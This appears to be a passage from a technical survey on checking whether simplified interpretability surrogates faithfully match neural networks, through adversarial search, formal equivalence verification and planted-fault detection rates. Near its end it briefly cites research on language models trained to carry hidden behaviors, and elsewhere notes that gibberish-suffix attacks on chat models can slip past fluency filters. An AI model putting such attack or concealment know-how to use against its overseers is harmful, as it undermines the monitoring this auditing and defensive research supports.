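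Limiting a search to valid images can still leave many disagreements. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested two digit classifiers that disagreed on 112 of 10,000 ordinary test images. In two hours, DiffGAN found about 8,000 generated images on which the two disagreed. About 6,500 of these were valid, judging by a sample that people checked.

### Likelihood limits for text

For text, a tester can use a language model's probability for a sentence as a measure of how natural it is. One option is to add this to the search objective:

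maximize D(f(x), g(x)) + λ ln p(x),

where p(x) is the probability and λ sets how much it counts. The trouble is that KL divergence has no upper limit, so a large enough disagreement can outweigh any penalty. With λ at 0.1, making a sentence ten trillion times less likely costs only 3 points, and the search will accept that if the divergence rises from 1 to 5. A fixed minimum probability prevents this trade.

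Either method fails when the language model gives nonsense a high probability. Golan and colleagues searched for eight-word sentences with such a minimum, starting each search from a natural sentence. People still tended to prefer the natural sentence to the one the search produced, even when the minimum was based on one of the strongest models. GPT-2 gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a probability about 40 billion times higher than the sentence that all ten people preferred to it. A filter based on GPT-2 could therefore keep the nonsense and discard the sentence people preferred.

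Choosing from text that people have written avoids this problem. Golan and colleagues also found pairs of Reddit sentences on which the models disagreed strongly, although the artificial sentences separated the models better. The search is also limited to text already in the collection.

### Checkers and people

A tester can also search freely and remove invalid inputs afterwards. Automated checkers often use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its training images. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar images poorly, so the checker treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an invalid image.

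Riccio and Tonella compared two such checkers with the judgments of 220 people. The checkers accepted 84% of the images overall and agreed with people on 78%. The table shows the share of each program's images accepted by people and by one of the checkers, which comes from *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*.

| Program | What it changes | Handwritten digits: people / checker | House numbers: people / checker | Pizza photos: people / checker |
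|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | Adds faint noise to a real image | 100% / 37% | 96% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepXplore | Changes the lighting or adds patches | 81% / 35% | 77% / 51% | 90% / 100% |
| Sinvad | Changes a generator's input numbers | 100% / 97% | 90% / 100% | 60% / 100% |
| Feature Perturbations | Changes a generator's early layers | 99% / 90% | 81% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | Moves the control points of a digit | 100% / 97% | 61% / 0% | not tested |

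People could read most of DeepJanus's house numbers, but the checker rejected all of them, probably because its training photos contained nothing like black-and-white outlines. On Sinvad's pizzas, it accepted images that people saw as a jumble of pieces. It did worst on DeepXplore's handwritten digits, agreeing with people on only 10 of 93 images. It accepted all 18 that people rejected and rejected 65 of the 75 that people accepted.

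*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* adds a validity checker's score to DeepXplore's search. For handwritten digits, this produced 5.6 times as many valid images, but the same checker decided which images were valid. A search that raises a checker's score may find images that the checker wrongly accepts, so the tester needs another way to judge the results.

People are better judges, but they don't always agree. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two people judging each image disagreed on about a quarter to a third of the house-number images, which the table leaves out. People are also slow, so they can usually check only a sample. Aghababaeyan and colleagues had three experts judge about 380 images per setting, enough to estimate the share of valid images to within about five percentage points.

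Which inputs count as valid also depends on the experts' instructions. Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted an even blend of two digits as invalid. But two classifiers are especially likely to disagree on blends, and real handwriting contains digits that could be either a 4 or a 9. If the surrogate will have to handle such digits, the tester should keep at least some of the blends.

### Natural inputs can be enough

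Some surrogates fail on natural, unoptimized inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) simplified small transformers and compared the simplified versions with the originals on new kinds of data.

Friedman and colleagues first trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their opening brackets. The second layer's attention head finds the matching bracket by comparing a vector for the current position with vectors for earlier positions. They simplified these vectors by keeping only the directions of greatest variation across 1,000 training strings, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

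With four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. The simplified model still encoded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but had lost some of the finer detail needed to find the right bracket.

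This is a smaller change in distribution than it may seem. The strings with familiar patterns had at most 30 symbols. Almost all the strings in a fresh random sample from the training distribution had new patterns, and the results on that sample were nearly the same as on longer strings with new patterns. An ordinary held-out sample would therefore have revealed this surrogate's errors.

Strings nested more than ten deep are a clearer case of new data. The original network got about 75% of its predictions right on them. A simplified model with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Another simplification, which puts all the attention on the highest-scoring position, matched the original well on every other test but was slightly more accurate on deep strings. A surrogate can therefore make the network look worse or better at handling new inputs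 than it is, depending on the simplification.

Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions, and tested them on new Java functions and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same on characters that the original model predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages. The gaps were largest on characters where the model had to repeat a name used earlier in the function. For one head, reduced from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on these characters was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

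Friedman and colleagues found no clear gap on Java functions nested more deeply than those in training. They suggest that other clues in human-written code help to predict the right bracket. A tester who tried only deeper nesting would have missed the problem with new languages.

The surrogate may disagree with the original network on unfamiliar inputs because the simplification drops directions that hardly vary in familiar data but matter elsewhere. Fitting the surrogate to more varied data might help, though an important direction can still vary too little to be kept.

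Later work supports this explanation. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on a small network's activations, then gradually rotates and rescales the distribution of inputs. The mismatch between autoencoder and network grows steadily, but adapting the autoencoder to the new inputs nearly removes it. But the adapted autoencoder is a different surrogate, so its success doesn't make the original more faithful.

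A surrogate may do poorly on new data because it was already poor on the original data. Rai and colleagues also tested an older method of finding circuits on variants of the IOI task in GPT-2. Six of its seven circuits had a faithfulness below 0.3 even on the variant used to find them, so their scores on other variants are little evidence about generalization. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of AI, recommends tests on new kinds of data but also cites evidence that common measures of faithfulness can be misleading on such data. A random surrogate is a useful baseline for these tests.

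### When the ranking depends on the region

Changing the input domain can also change which surrogate looks best. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained networks to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. Each network had two hidden layers of two neurons each, so the researchers could list every subcircuit. Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs.

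To choose between the subcircuits, the researchers added noise to the inputs and also tried much larger values, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1). In one network trained on noisy inputs, the best two subcircuits remained hard to tell apart. In another trained with almost no noise, one subcircuit did better on noisy inputs and the other on larger values.

Both sides of the argument over realistic inputs can use this result. Training fixed the second network's answers at only four points, so its behavior far from them was mostly accidental. It seems odd to choose an explanation of XOR by how well it matches that behavior. But someone who tested only the four intended inputs would not have noticed how differently the two subcircuits behave elsewhere, and could have made bad predictions with either.

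The researchers conclude that comparing outputs can't settle which subcircuit is right, even over a wide domain, but suggest that the comparison is more reliable when the network closely follows the intended rule. This is only a toy example, but most networks are probably more like the second one, with large regions of input space where training did little to determine their outputs.

### Which inputs should count?

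The best argument for restricting the search to realistic inputs is that most explanations are about a particular task. Wang and colleagues proposed their circuit to explain how GPT-2 picks a name in a certain kind of sentence, so the circuit's failure on random characters wouldn't refute their explanation. Requiring agreement on such inputs could also make the surrogate too large to understand.

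The argument against limiting the search is that nobody knows exactly which inputs will matter. A realism checker trained on the same data as the network tends to reject whatever was missing from that data, and the network's behavior is hardest to predict on those inputs. The inputs people give a network also change over time, as when someone uses a model trained on Java to process PHP code.

Some people and programs also look for unusual inputs. Suppose a company uses a readable surrogate to choose chemical formulas that the original network would score highly. An optimizer will favor formulas that the surrogate overrates, even if they look nothing like the ones used to test it. Similarly, some attacks on chat models add strings of gibberish that a fluency filter would have removed from the test.

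The right domain therefore depends on what the surrogate is for.

| Use of the surrogate | Inputs to search |
|---|---|
| Explaining how the network does one task | The task's template, reworded versions and prompts that the network gets wrong |
| Predicting the network in ordinary use | Recent real inputs, including some from sources not used to build the surrogate |
| Choosing inputs with an optimizer | Anything the optimizer can propose |
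| Predicting the network under attack | Anything an attacker can send |

When it is not known how the surrogate will be used, the tester can search real inputs first, then generated inputs, and finally any input the network accepts. Reporting these results separately is more informative than combining them into one score. For example, a surrogate may still be a good account of how a network classifies digits if it fails only on noise, but not if it fails on clearly written sevens. Formal verification involves the same choice, and some methods cover only inputs on which the network's confidence is high.

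## When can a proof replace the search?

A failed search may have missed a disagreement that a better search would find, whereas a proof rules out disagreement on every input in a stated domain. The simplest proof is to run both models on every input, which means checking about a million inputs in the twenty-bit example. Images have far too many possible values for this, so programs called verifiers check whole regions of inputs at once.

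### Two kinds of equivalence

Let X be a region of inputs, such as every image whose pixels each lie within 0.01 of the same pixel in a given photo. Two models f and g are ε-equivalent on X if

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in X,

where the bars stand for the size of the difference, often the largest gap in any single output. In other words, the maximum discrepancy stays below the tolerance ε. The models are top-1 equivalent on X if they give their highest score to the same label for every x in X.

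As with KL divergence and the top token, neither property guarantees the other.

### From a region to a verdict

A verifier can join f and g at a shared input into a single network that outputs f(x) − g(x). It then computes an interval guaranteed to contain this difference everywhere in X. If the interval lies within the tolerance, the proof is complete. If not, the models may disagree somewhere, or the interval may just be too wide. The verifier can test a few inputs for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits X and repeats the process on each part. It ends with a proof if every part passes, a counterexample if an input fails, or a timeout.

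For example, suppose the original network is a single neuron, f(x) = max(0, x), the surrogate is g(x) = max(0, 0.9x), and x ranges from −1 to 1. The true difference is never more than 0.1, and we want to prove it is less than 0.2. The crudest method bounds each model separately and subtracts one interval from the other.

| Range of x | f(x) | g(x) | Bound on f(x) − g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.9 | −0.9 to 1 |
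| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.9 | −0.9 to 1 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.81 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.19 |

The bound for the whole range is useless because it allows f to be 1 while g is 0, which no single x can produce. Splitting the range at zero is enough to prove that f and g agree within the tolerance on the left half. Cutting the right half into ten equal parts proves it there too, since the largest bound, in the last row, is below 0.2. If the tolerance were 0.05, no amount of splitting would give a proof, because x = 1 would be a counterexample.

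Ten parts are enough for one input, but cutting the range of each of 784 pixels into ten would give 10^784 parts. Verifiers therefore often split on neurons. The neurons in the example are ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative and output it unchanged when it is positive. Each of these two cases is linear, so it is easy to bound exactly. But 50 neurons whose inputs could be either negative or positive may still require 2^50 cases, or about a million billion.

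If the surrogate is a decision tree, its leaves already divide the inputs into boxes. For each box, a verifier can try to prove that f gives the leaf's label to every input in the box.

### Tracking the difference itself

The crude method needed so many parts because it did not use the fact that both neurons receive the same x. A better method tracks the difference between the two neurons. Their inputs are x and 0.9x, which differ by at most 0.1. A ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.1, and the proof needs no splitting.

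The same idea works in deeper networks. Suppose a connection has weight w and carries activation a in one network, and has weight w′ and carries activation a′ in the other. Then

wa − w′a′ = w(a − a′) + (w − w′)a′,

so the difference passed to the next layer is small if the weights and the activations are both close.

This approach, called differential verification, was developed for compressed networks. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) illustrates it on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each, compressed by rounding every weight to a whole number. With both inputs between −2 and 2, the methods the paper compares give these bounds on the difference in output.

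| Method | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|
| Bound each network separately, then subtract | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| Track the difference as a plain interval (an earlier tool, ReluDiff) | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| Let the bounds vary with the neurons' inputs | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| Also give some hidden differences their own symbol, so that errors can cancel later | −1.65 to 1.18 |

On 49 networks, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff and up to five times more accurate. It requires the two networks to have the same structure and differ only in their weights. A circuit under zero ablation meets this requirement, because removing a component amounts to setting its weights to zero. But then the weights differ a lot, so the method loses much of its advantage.

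In the extreme case of two identical copies of a network, separate bounds can't prove that the copies are equal, but tracking the difference gives exactly zero, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) points out. For two programs that should carry out the same computation, *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) applies result-preserving rewriting rules until the two outputs match. This wouldn't work for most surrogates, because they only approximate the original.

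*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that also handles networks with different structures. It sends a whole set of inputs through the first network and splits the set wherever a ReLU could be either on or off. The first network is linear on each resulting piece. The method then sends each piece through the second network in the same way, so both networks are linear on the final pieces and the largest difference is easy to compute. It returns either a proof or a counterexample, whereas NeuroDiff returns only "verified" or "undetermined".

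The number of pieces can grow exponentially, and the first version took about 15 hours on nine test problems. Networks with nearly equal weights are awkward for this method because corresponding ReLUs switch at almost the same inputs, leaving very thin pieces between them. Differential verification, by contrast, works best on these networks.

*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes a method that can construct the entire region where two networks differ by more than ε. That region would be more useful than a single counterexample for repairing a surrogate, because it shows how far the fault extends.

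### Covering large regions

Most of these proofs cover a small neighborhood of a chosen input. Top-1 equivalence is usually false on larger regions. If two classifiers place the boundary between "cat" and "dog" even slightly differently, they disagree on every input between the two boundaries.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) requires agreement only where the original network is confident. If f gives its top label a probability of at least 90%, the other labels share at most 10%, so the top label is at least nine times as probable as any of them. Its score before conversion to probabilities therefore leads by at least ln 9, or about 2.2. If the verifier proves that no score differs between f and g by more than 1.09, just under half that lead, g must choose the same label.

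This also suggests why tracking differences helps here but not with plain top-1 equivalence, as Teuber and colleagues found. When f's two best labels are almost tied, even a tiny difference between the two models' scores can make their top labels differ, so a bound on that difference is of little use.

The tool VeryDiff represents each activation as a linear expression in the inputs plus error terms, and uses another such expression for the difference between the networks. On confidence-based questions, it proved 327% more cases than α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN, it was typically more than 300 times faster.

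The proof doesn't cover inputs on which the network is unsure, and some of those matter, since the circuits for picking out a name often failed to reproduce GPT-2's errors. The guarantee also depends on which inputs the network is confident about. If it is confident about random noise, the proof would have to cover that noise too, and if it is rarely confident, the proof would cover few inputs.

### Circuits that come with a proof

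Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier while searching for a circuit. They define two guarantees.

- **Input robustness.** The tester fixes the values that replace everything outside the circuit, for example at zero. The circuit's output must then stay within a tolerance δ of the network's on every input in a neighborhood of some reference images.
- **Patching robustness.** The input is one of the reference images, but the replacement values can be any that the network produces on some input in the neighborhood. This is resample ablation with a continuous range of corrupted inputs.

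One way to check input robustness is to place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input. The verifier treats the pair as one large network and bounds the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the full network runs on a corrupted input while the circuit runs on the reference image, and the full network's activations replace those missing from the circuit. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a language for writing verification queries, allows a single query to refer to several networks.

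The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and goes through its components one at a time, from the last layers to the first, removing each one if the remaining circuit still passes a test. Hadad and colleagues compared two tests for input robustness. The first ran the circuit on three reference images of the same class, and the second required a proof that the circuit held throughout the neighborhoods of those images. They repeated the comparison for at least 100 sets of three images from each dataset, then used the verifier to check how many of the circuits found with the first test also held throughout the neighborhoods.

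| Dataset | Components in the network | Sampled circuits: size | Held throughout | Time | Proved circuits: size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | just over 30 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

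The proved circuits necessarily held in 100% of cases, because the search kept only removals that the verifier approved. They were slightly larger than the sampled circuits. The figures exclude the 1% to 5% of sampled circuits for which the verifier ran out of time.

The comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage, because the sampled test checked only three inputs and never searched their neighborhoods for a disagreement. A gradient search might have exposed many of the bad circuits in seconds. The experiment therefore shows that agreement on three images is weak evidence, but it doesn't show how much a proof adds to a good search.

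The guarantee is also narrow. Each circuit comes with a proof for three images and their close neighbors. For traffic signs, the neighbors are almost indistinguishable from the originals, so the proof doesn't extend to other images of the same sign. The tolerance applies only to the score for the correct label, which may differ by up to 2 between the circuit and the network on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Another label could therefore score higher in the circuit without breaking the guarantee.

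Hadad and colleagues tried other measures on MNIST. They found that 73% of the sampled circuits held when the correct label had to keep at least half of its lead over the runner-up, but only 6% held when every score had to stay within 4.

Larger neighborhoods make proofs slower and circuits bigger. On MNIST, when each pixel could change by 0.005, the proved circuits averaged 14.5 neurons and 46% of the sampled circuits held. At 0.05, the proved circuits averaged 28.8 neurons, most of the network, and none of the sampled circuits held. On TaxiNet, doubling the allowed change from 0.005 to 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of the eight components in the circuit. A proof over a wide enough region may therefore be possible only for a surrogate too complicated to be useful.

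The results for patching robustness were similar. Depending on the dataset, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zero ablation held for every allowed replacement value, as did 33% to 63% of those found with mean ablation. The proved circuits were about the same size as the others, but on CIFAR-10 they kept about 66 of the 72 components.

A proof can also deal with components that cancel. In the earlier example, A adds 5 to the output and B subtracts 5, so a search that removes one component at a time would keep both. Hadad and colleagues prove that such a search ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed, provided three conditions hold. The test must require both kinds of robustness, the replacement values must come from a neighborhood at least as large as the one for inputs, and any mixture of activations from different inputs must count as possible. The last condition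 is strong because activations in a real network depend on each other.

### Guarantees about something else

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that a circuit would stay the same if someone slightly changed the dataset used to find it, but not that the circuit agrees with the network. The method runs an existing circuit-finding algorithm 1,000 times, each time on a random subset of the examples, and includes a component in the certified circuit only if the algorithm selects it in nearly every run.

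The certificate covers any combination of up to r additions, deletions and substitutions, where

r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln(p), rounded down.

Here p is the chance of leaving out each example in a run, and τ is the share of runs that must select the component. In the main image experiments, p is 0.6 and τ is 0.95, so r is 1. With 99.9% confidence, changing any one example would leave every certified component in place. Setting p to 0.99 would raise r to 59, but then each run would use only about one example in a hundred.

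This method needs no verifier and works on GPT-2. But a stable circuit isn't necessarily faithful, since an algorithm that ignored the data and always returned the same circuit would be perfectly stable. On one set of difficult photos, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so they must have disagreed on at least 87% of the photos. Each circuit is for a single class and was tested only on photos of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would get a perfect score on crocodiles.

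*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of the original network. Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models do this by paying far more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to write shorter proofs, which assume the worst about any part of the model that the explanation leaves out.

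| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the separate paths through the model one by one | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how each path works | 2 million | 70.2% |

In this task, accuracy means agreement with the rule "output the largest number", so the second proof also shows that this very simple surrogate matches the network on at least 95.3% of inputs. The proof bounds average disagreement without sampling error, and it takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to run the network on every input. A proof about accuracy is also a proof about agreement here only because the surrogate is the correct rule for the task. It would not show whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as its network.

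The third proof loses so much because it has to allow for small, patternless errors in different parts of the model all adding up in the same direction, which mostly doesn't happen in practice. Gross and colleagues see this as a key obstacle to short proofs, and it would get worse with more layers.

### How hard can it get?

For ReLU networks, ε-equivalence and top-1 equivalence are both coNP-complete. Teuber and colleagues proved the first in 2021 and the second in 2024. Anyone can check a counterexample quickly by running both models. But an algorithm that always quickly determined whether one exists would mean that P equals NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

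Restricting the number of inputs doesn't remove the difficulty. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that verification remains NP-hard for a network with a single input and a single output. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives an algorithm whose running time grows as

n^((ℓ − 1)d),

where n is the width of the network, ℓ the number of layers and d the number of inputs. For three layers of 100 neurons and two inputs, this is 100^4, or 100 million. For the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, it is 10^3136.

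These results concern the worst case. Many real problems are much easier, especially when the region is small enough that most ReLUs are either always on or always off within it. Verifiers therefore succeed on small neighborhoods but can fail when the neighborhood is made modestly larger.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers are harder to verify than the networks discussed so far because their attention layers multiply activations by each other and their normalization layers divide by a quantity that depends on the input. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed the normalization layers from a model the size of GPT-2, then searched it for small circuits that choose the right closing quotation mark or bracket. One bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to find it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A circuit chosen with more prompts got 255 of 256.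 The only bracket circuit with a perfect score on new prompts kept all 144 attention heads.

Somani then made a proof possible by replacing the computation of where an attention head attends with a short program and retraining only the weights attached to that program. The resulting quotation-mark circuit has three connections. In 67 seconds, the verifier proved that the circuit makes the right choice on all 1,280 listed prompts, and that no sufficiently small change to its final activations would alter that choice. Running the circuit on the prompts would have been enough to establish the first result, but not the second, which covers infinitely many possible changes.

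The proof applies to the rebuilt model's circuit. The earlier version of the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right with both of the selected attention heads removed, so it had another way to do the task. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Here, rounding changed the relevant scores by at most about 0.00000001.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) leave the language model as it is and verify one layer at a time. They study transcoders, which replace an MLP, and sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations. For each sentence, they make reworded versions, record the activations at the layer and compute the smallest box that contains them all. They then use a gradient search to look for the largest error inside the box and a verifier to prove an upper limit on it. The true maximum lies between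 the largest error found and the proven limit. The table gives the median results for an early layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters.

| Rewording | Largest error found by search | Upper limit proved |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| All earlier content words replaced | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Sentence rewritten by a language model | 0.187 | 1.935 |

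For one synonym substitution, the proved limit is about four times the largest error found, and for a full rewrite, about ten times. A tester can narrow the gap by searching harder or proving a tighter limit. The proved limit and the largest error found both rose in later layers on all five language models tested, so the growing error isn't just a weakness of the verifier. Checking one sentence at one layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

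Ladner and Althoff also retrained a GPT-2 autoencoder to keep the provable error small. This lowered the upper limit on the error by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. But the limit was higher for inputs very close to the original sentence. When each activation could change by only 0.01, it was 30 for the retrained autoencoder and 11 for the standard one. Retraining apparently made the autoencoder less accurate on the sentence itself, although it was more reliable across rewordings.

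These limits apply to the output of one layer, and a small error there could still change the model's next word. The boxes also contain combinations of activations that may not correspond to any sentence, so the largest error in a box may never occur in practice. To verify a whole model, Ladner and Althoff propose proving that the outputs of each layer stay inside the box used for the next. In GPT-2's sixth layer, the box is still about five times too small for that.

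## How much searching is enough for agreement to count as evidence?

Proving agreement is infeasible for most surrogates of large networks, so testers usually have to rely on searches that found no disagreement. The strength of this evidence depends on the detection rate, the probability that the search finds a disagreement of a stated kind when one exists. If the search would have found nothing even when a disagreement existed, finding nothing is no evidence of agreement.

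### What a failed search does to the odds

Let p be the probability, before the search, that the surrogate and the network disagree somewhere in the input domain by more than the tolerance. Let d be the detection rate. The search can find nothing because there is no disagreement, which has probability 1 − p, or because there is one and the search misses it, which has probability p(1 − d). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a disagreement after a failed search is

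p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

The formula leaves out false alarms, because the tester can confirm any counterexample by running both models.

| Probability before the search | After failure, d = 20% | After failure, d = 90% | After failure, d = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 44% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 88% | 47% | 8% |

For many surrogates, a 50% prior probability that a disagreement exists is optimistic. Someone who accepted some mismatch to get a small tree should expect disagreements, at least with a tight tolerance. If the prior is 90% and the search has a 90% chance of finding a disagreement when one exists, a failed search still leaves about a 47% chance that one exists.

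Most searches find some kinds of disagreement more reliably than others. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a broad disagreement, a 25% chance of a narrow one and a 50% chance of none. The search finds 95% of broad disagreements and 5% of narrow ones. If it finds nothing, the chance of a broad disagreement drops to about 2%, but the chance of a narrow one rises to about 32%. Running the same search again would be a poor use of time because it would probably miss a narrow disagreement again.

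Repeating a search helps only if its failures are partly due to luck. If every run has an independent 20% chance of finding a given disagreement, ten runs have an 89% chance of finding it. But if the search always finds the same fifth of disagreements and never the rest, the nine extra runs find nothing new.

### Measuring the detection rate

The tester can estimate d by planting disagreements and counting how many the search finds. One way is to copy the original network, change the copy's output only on a known set of inputs, and search for a difference between the two. The tester repeats this with sets that make up one in 100 inputs, one in 10,000 and one in a million to get a detection rate for each level of rarity.

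Changing outputs directly creates a fault that may be harder to find than a typical disagreement, because no gradual change leads to it. The tester can also damage the surrogate in ways that fit its structure, such as merging two states of an automaton, cutting a branch off a tree or removing a component from a circuit. A damaged surrogate may have other disagreements with the network, so the tester should count a success only when the search finds one that the damage caused.

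If the search finds all 20 of 20 planted faults, the tester can be 95% confident only that its detection rate is at least 86%. For a search that finds nothing to lower the probability of a fault from 50% to 1%, its detection rate must be about 99%. To establish that rate with the same confidence, the tester must plant about 300 faults and the search must find them all. Lowering the probability to 5% requires 56 planted faults, again all found.

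In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) planted adversarial examples to check whether searches could find them. They studied 13 published defenses, which are methods meant to stop small changes to an image from changing the network's label. For each test image, they replaced the defended network's last layer with one trained to separate slightly altered versions of the image from versions altered by the maximum allowed amount. The new network gave the more heavily altered versions a different label, so each was a known adversarial example. They then ran the search that the defense's creators had used and required it to succeed on at least 95% of the images.

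Eleven of the 13 searches failed. One of these found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images, because its code let part of the network change during the search. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the code and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, and the search then succeeded on every image. When they ran the corrected search on the real defense, the network's accuracy under attack fell from the published 60% to 1% or less.

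The evaluations that used the two passing searches were also flawed. In one, the planted examples were so easy that random sampling found them more than 75% of the time. In the other, the search worked, but its users had given it the wrong labels to attack, which the planted test couldn't reveal. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the search nearly always succeeds, then comparing the search with random sampling on the same number of queries. Without that comparison, a tester could make the test easy enough for any search to pass.

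Most of the 13 defenses had already fallen to other researchers, so these results don't show how common weak searches are.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted more varied flaws. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary cutoff. The language model GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times using only queries, without knowing which ones were flawed. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 sessions on flawed copies.

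All three misses were of the same flaw. Repeating the search didn't help, so the result counts as 24 independent trials rather than 72, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The missed flaw affected 18% of patients but changed their predictions only slightly. The language model always found another flaw that affected 1% of patients but changed their predictions more than six times as much. Detection rates should therefore be reported with both the size and the rarity of the disagreement.

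### Circuits known in advance

Some transformers come with a known circuit. A tool called Tracr converts a short program into a transformer's weights, so the program determines which components do the work. Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used two such transformers, along with four circuits that people had found in trained models. They applied three tests:

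- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the remaining model's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** The circuit should contain no unnecessary connections.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
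| Both Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The Tracr results show that a correct circuit can pass all three tests. They don't provide a detection rate, because none of those circuits were wrong. A tester could measure the detection rate by removing connections from the Tracr circuits and counting how many of the damaged versions fail.

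Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. A circuit passes either test when there isn't enough evidence to reject it, so testing on fewer inputs makes it easier to pass. A circuit could also pass the equivalence test by doing much better than the model on half the inputs and much worse on the other half.

The choice of ablation also affects how well a test identifies poor circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size by their faithfulness scores and by their behavior on new inputs. In one group of circuits, the scores gave the wrong ranking in 24.4% of comparisons under resample ablation and 46.2% under mean ablation. The circuits were the same both times, so a detection rate measured with one ablation may not hold for another.

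### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Planted faults can be much easier to find than natural ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) compares how well fuzzers find planted and natural bugs in ordinary software. Fuzzers are programs that try huge numbers of inputs in search of a crash. None of them found any of the software's 50 known natural bugs. The planted bugs were significantly easier to find, possibly because of where they lay relative to the parts of the program that fuzzers usually reach.

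Language models that researchers train to have a hidden behavior pose a similar problem. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 of these models and found that the training left traces in their activations even on unrelated text. The traces were probably much stronger than ordinary training would leave. The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible.

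People can also plant only the flaws they think of, as *Auditing the Audit* (2026) points out. Liu and Yang's script found all 24 flaws they had planted, but they knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it. Their instructions to GPT-6 Astra named the same three kinds. Neither result shows how many flaws of an unexpected kind a search would find.

If a search finds 90% of planted faults but hardly any natural ones, then a failed search should leave an even prior probability of a fault close to 50%, rather than lower it to the 9% calculated from the planted faults. The tester should therefore include natural disagreements when measuring the search's detection rate, where possible. For instance, a search for faults in IOI circuits should be able to rediscover that the object in a sentence can change which name GPT-2 prefers.

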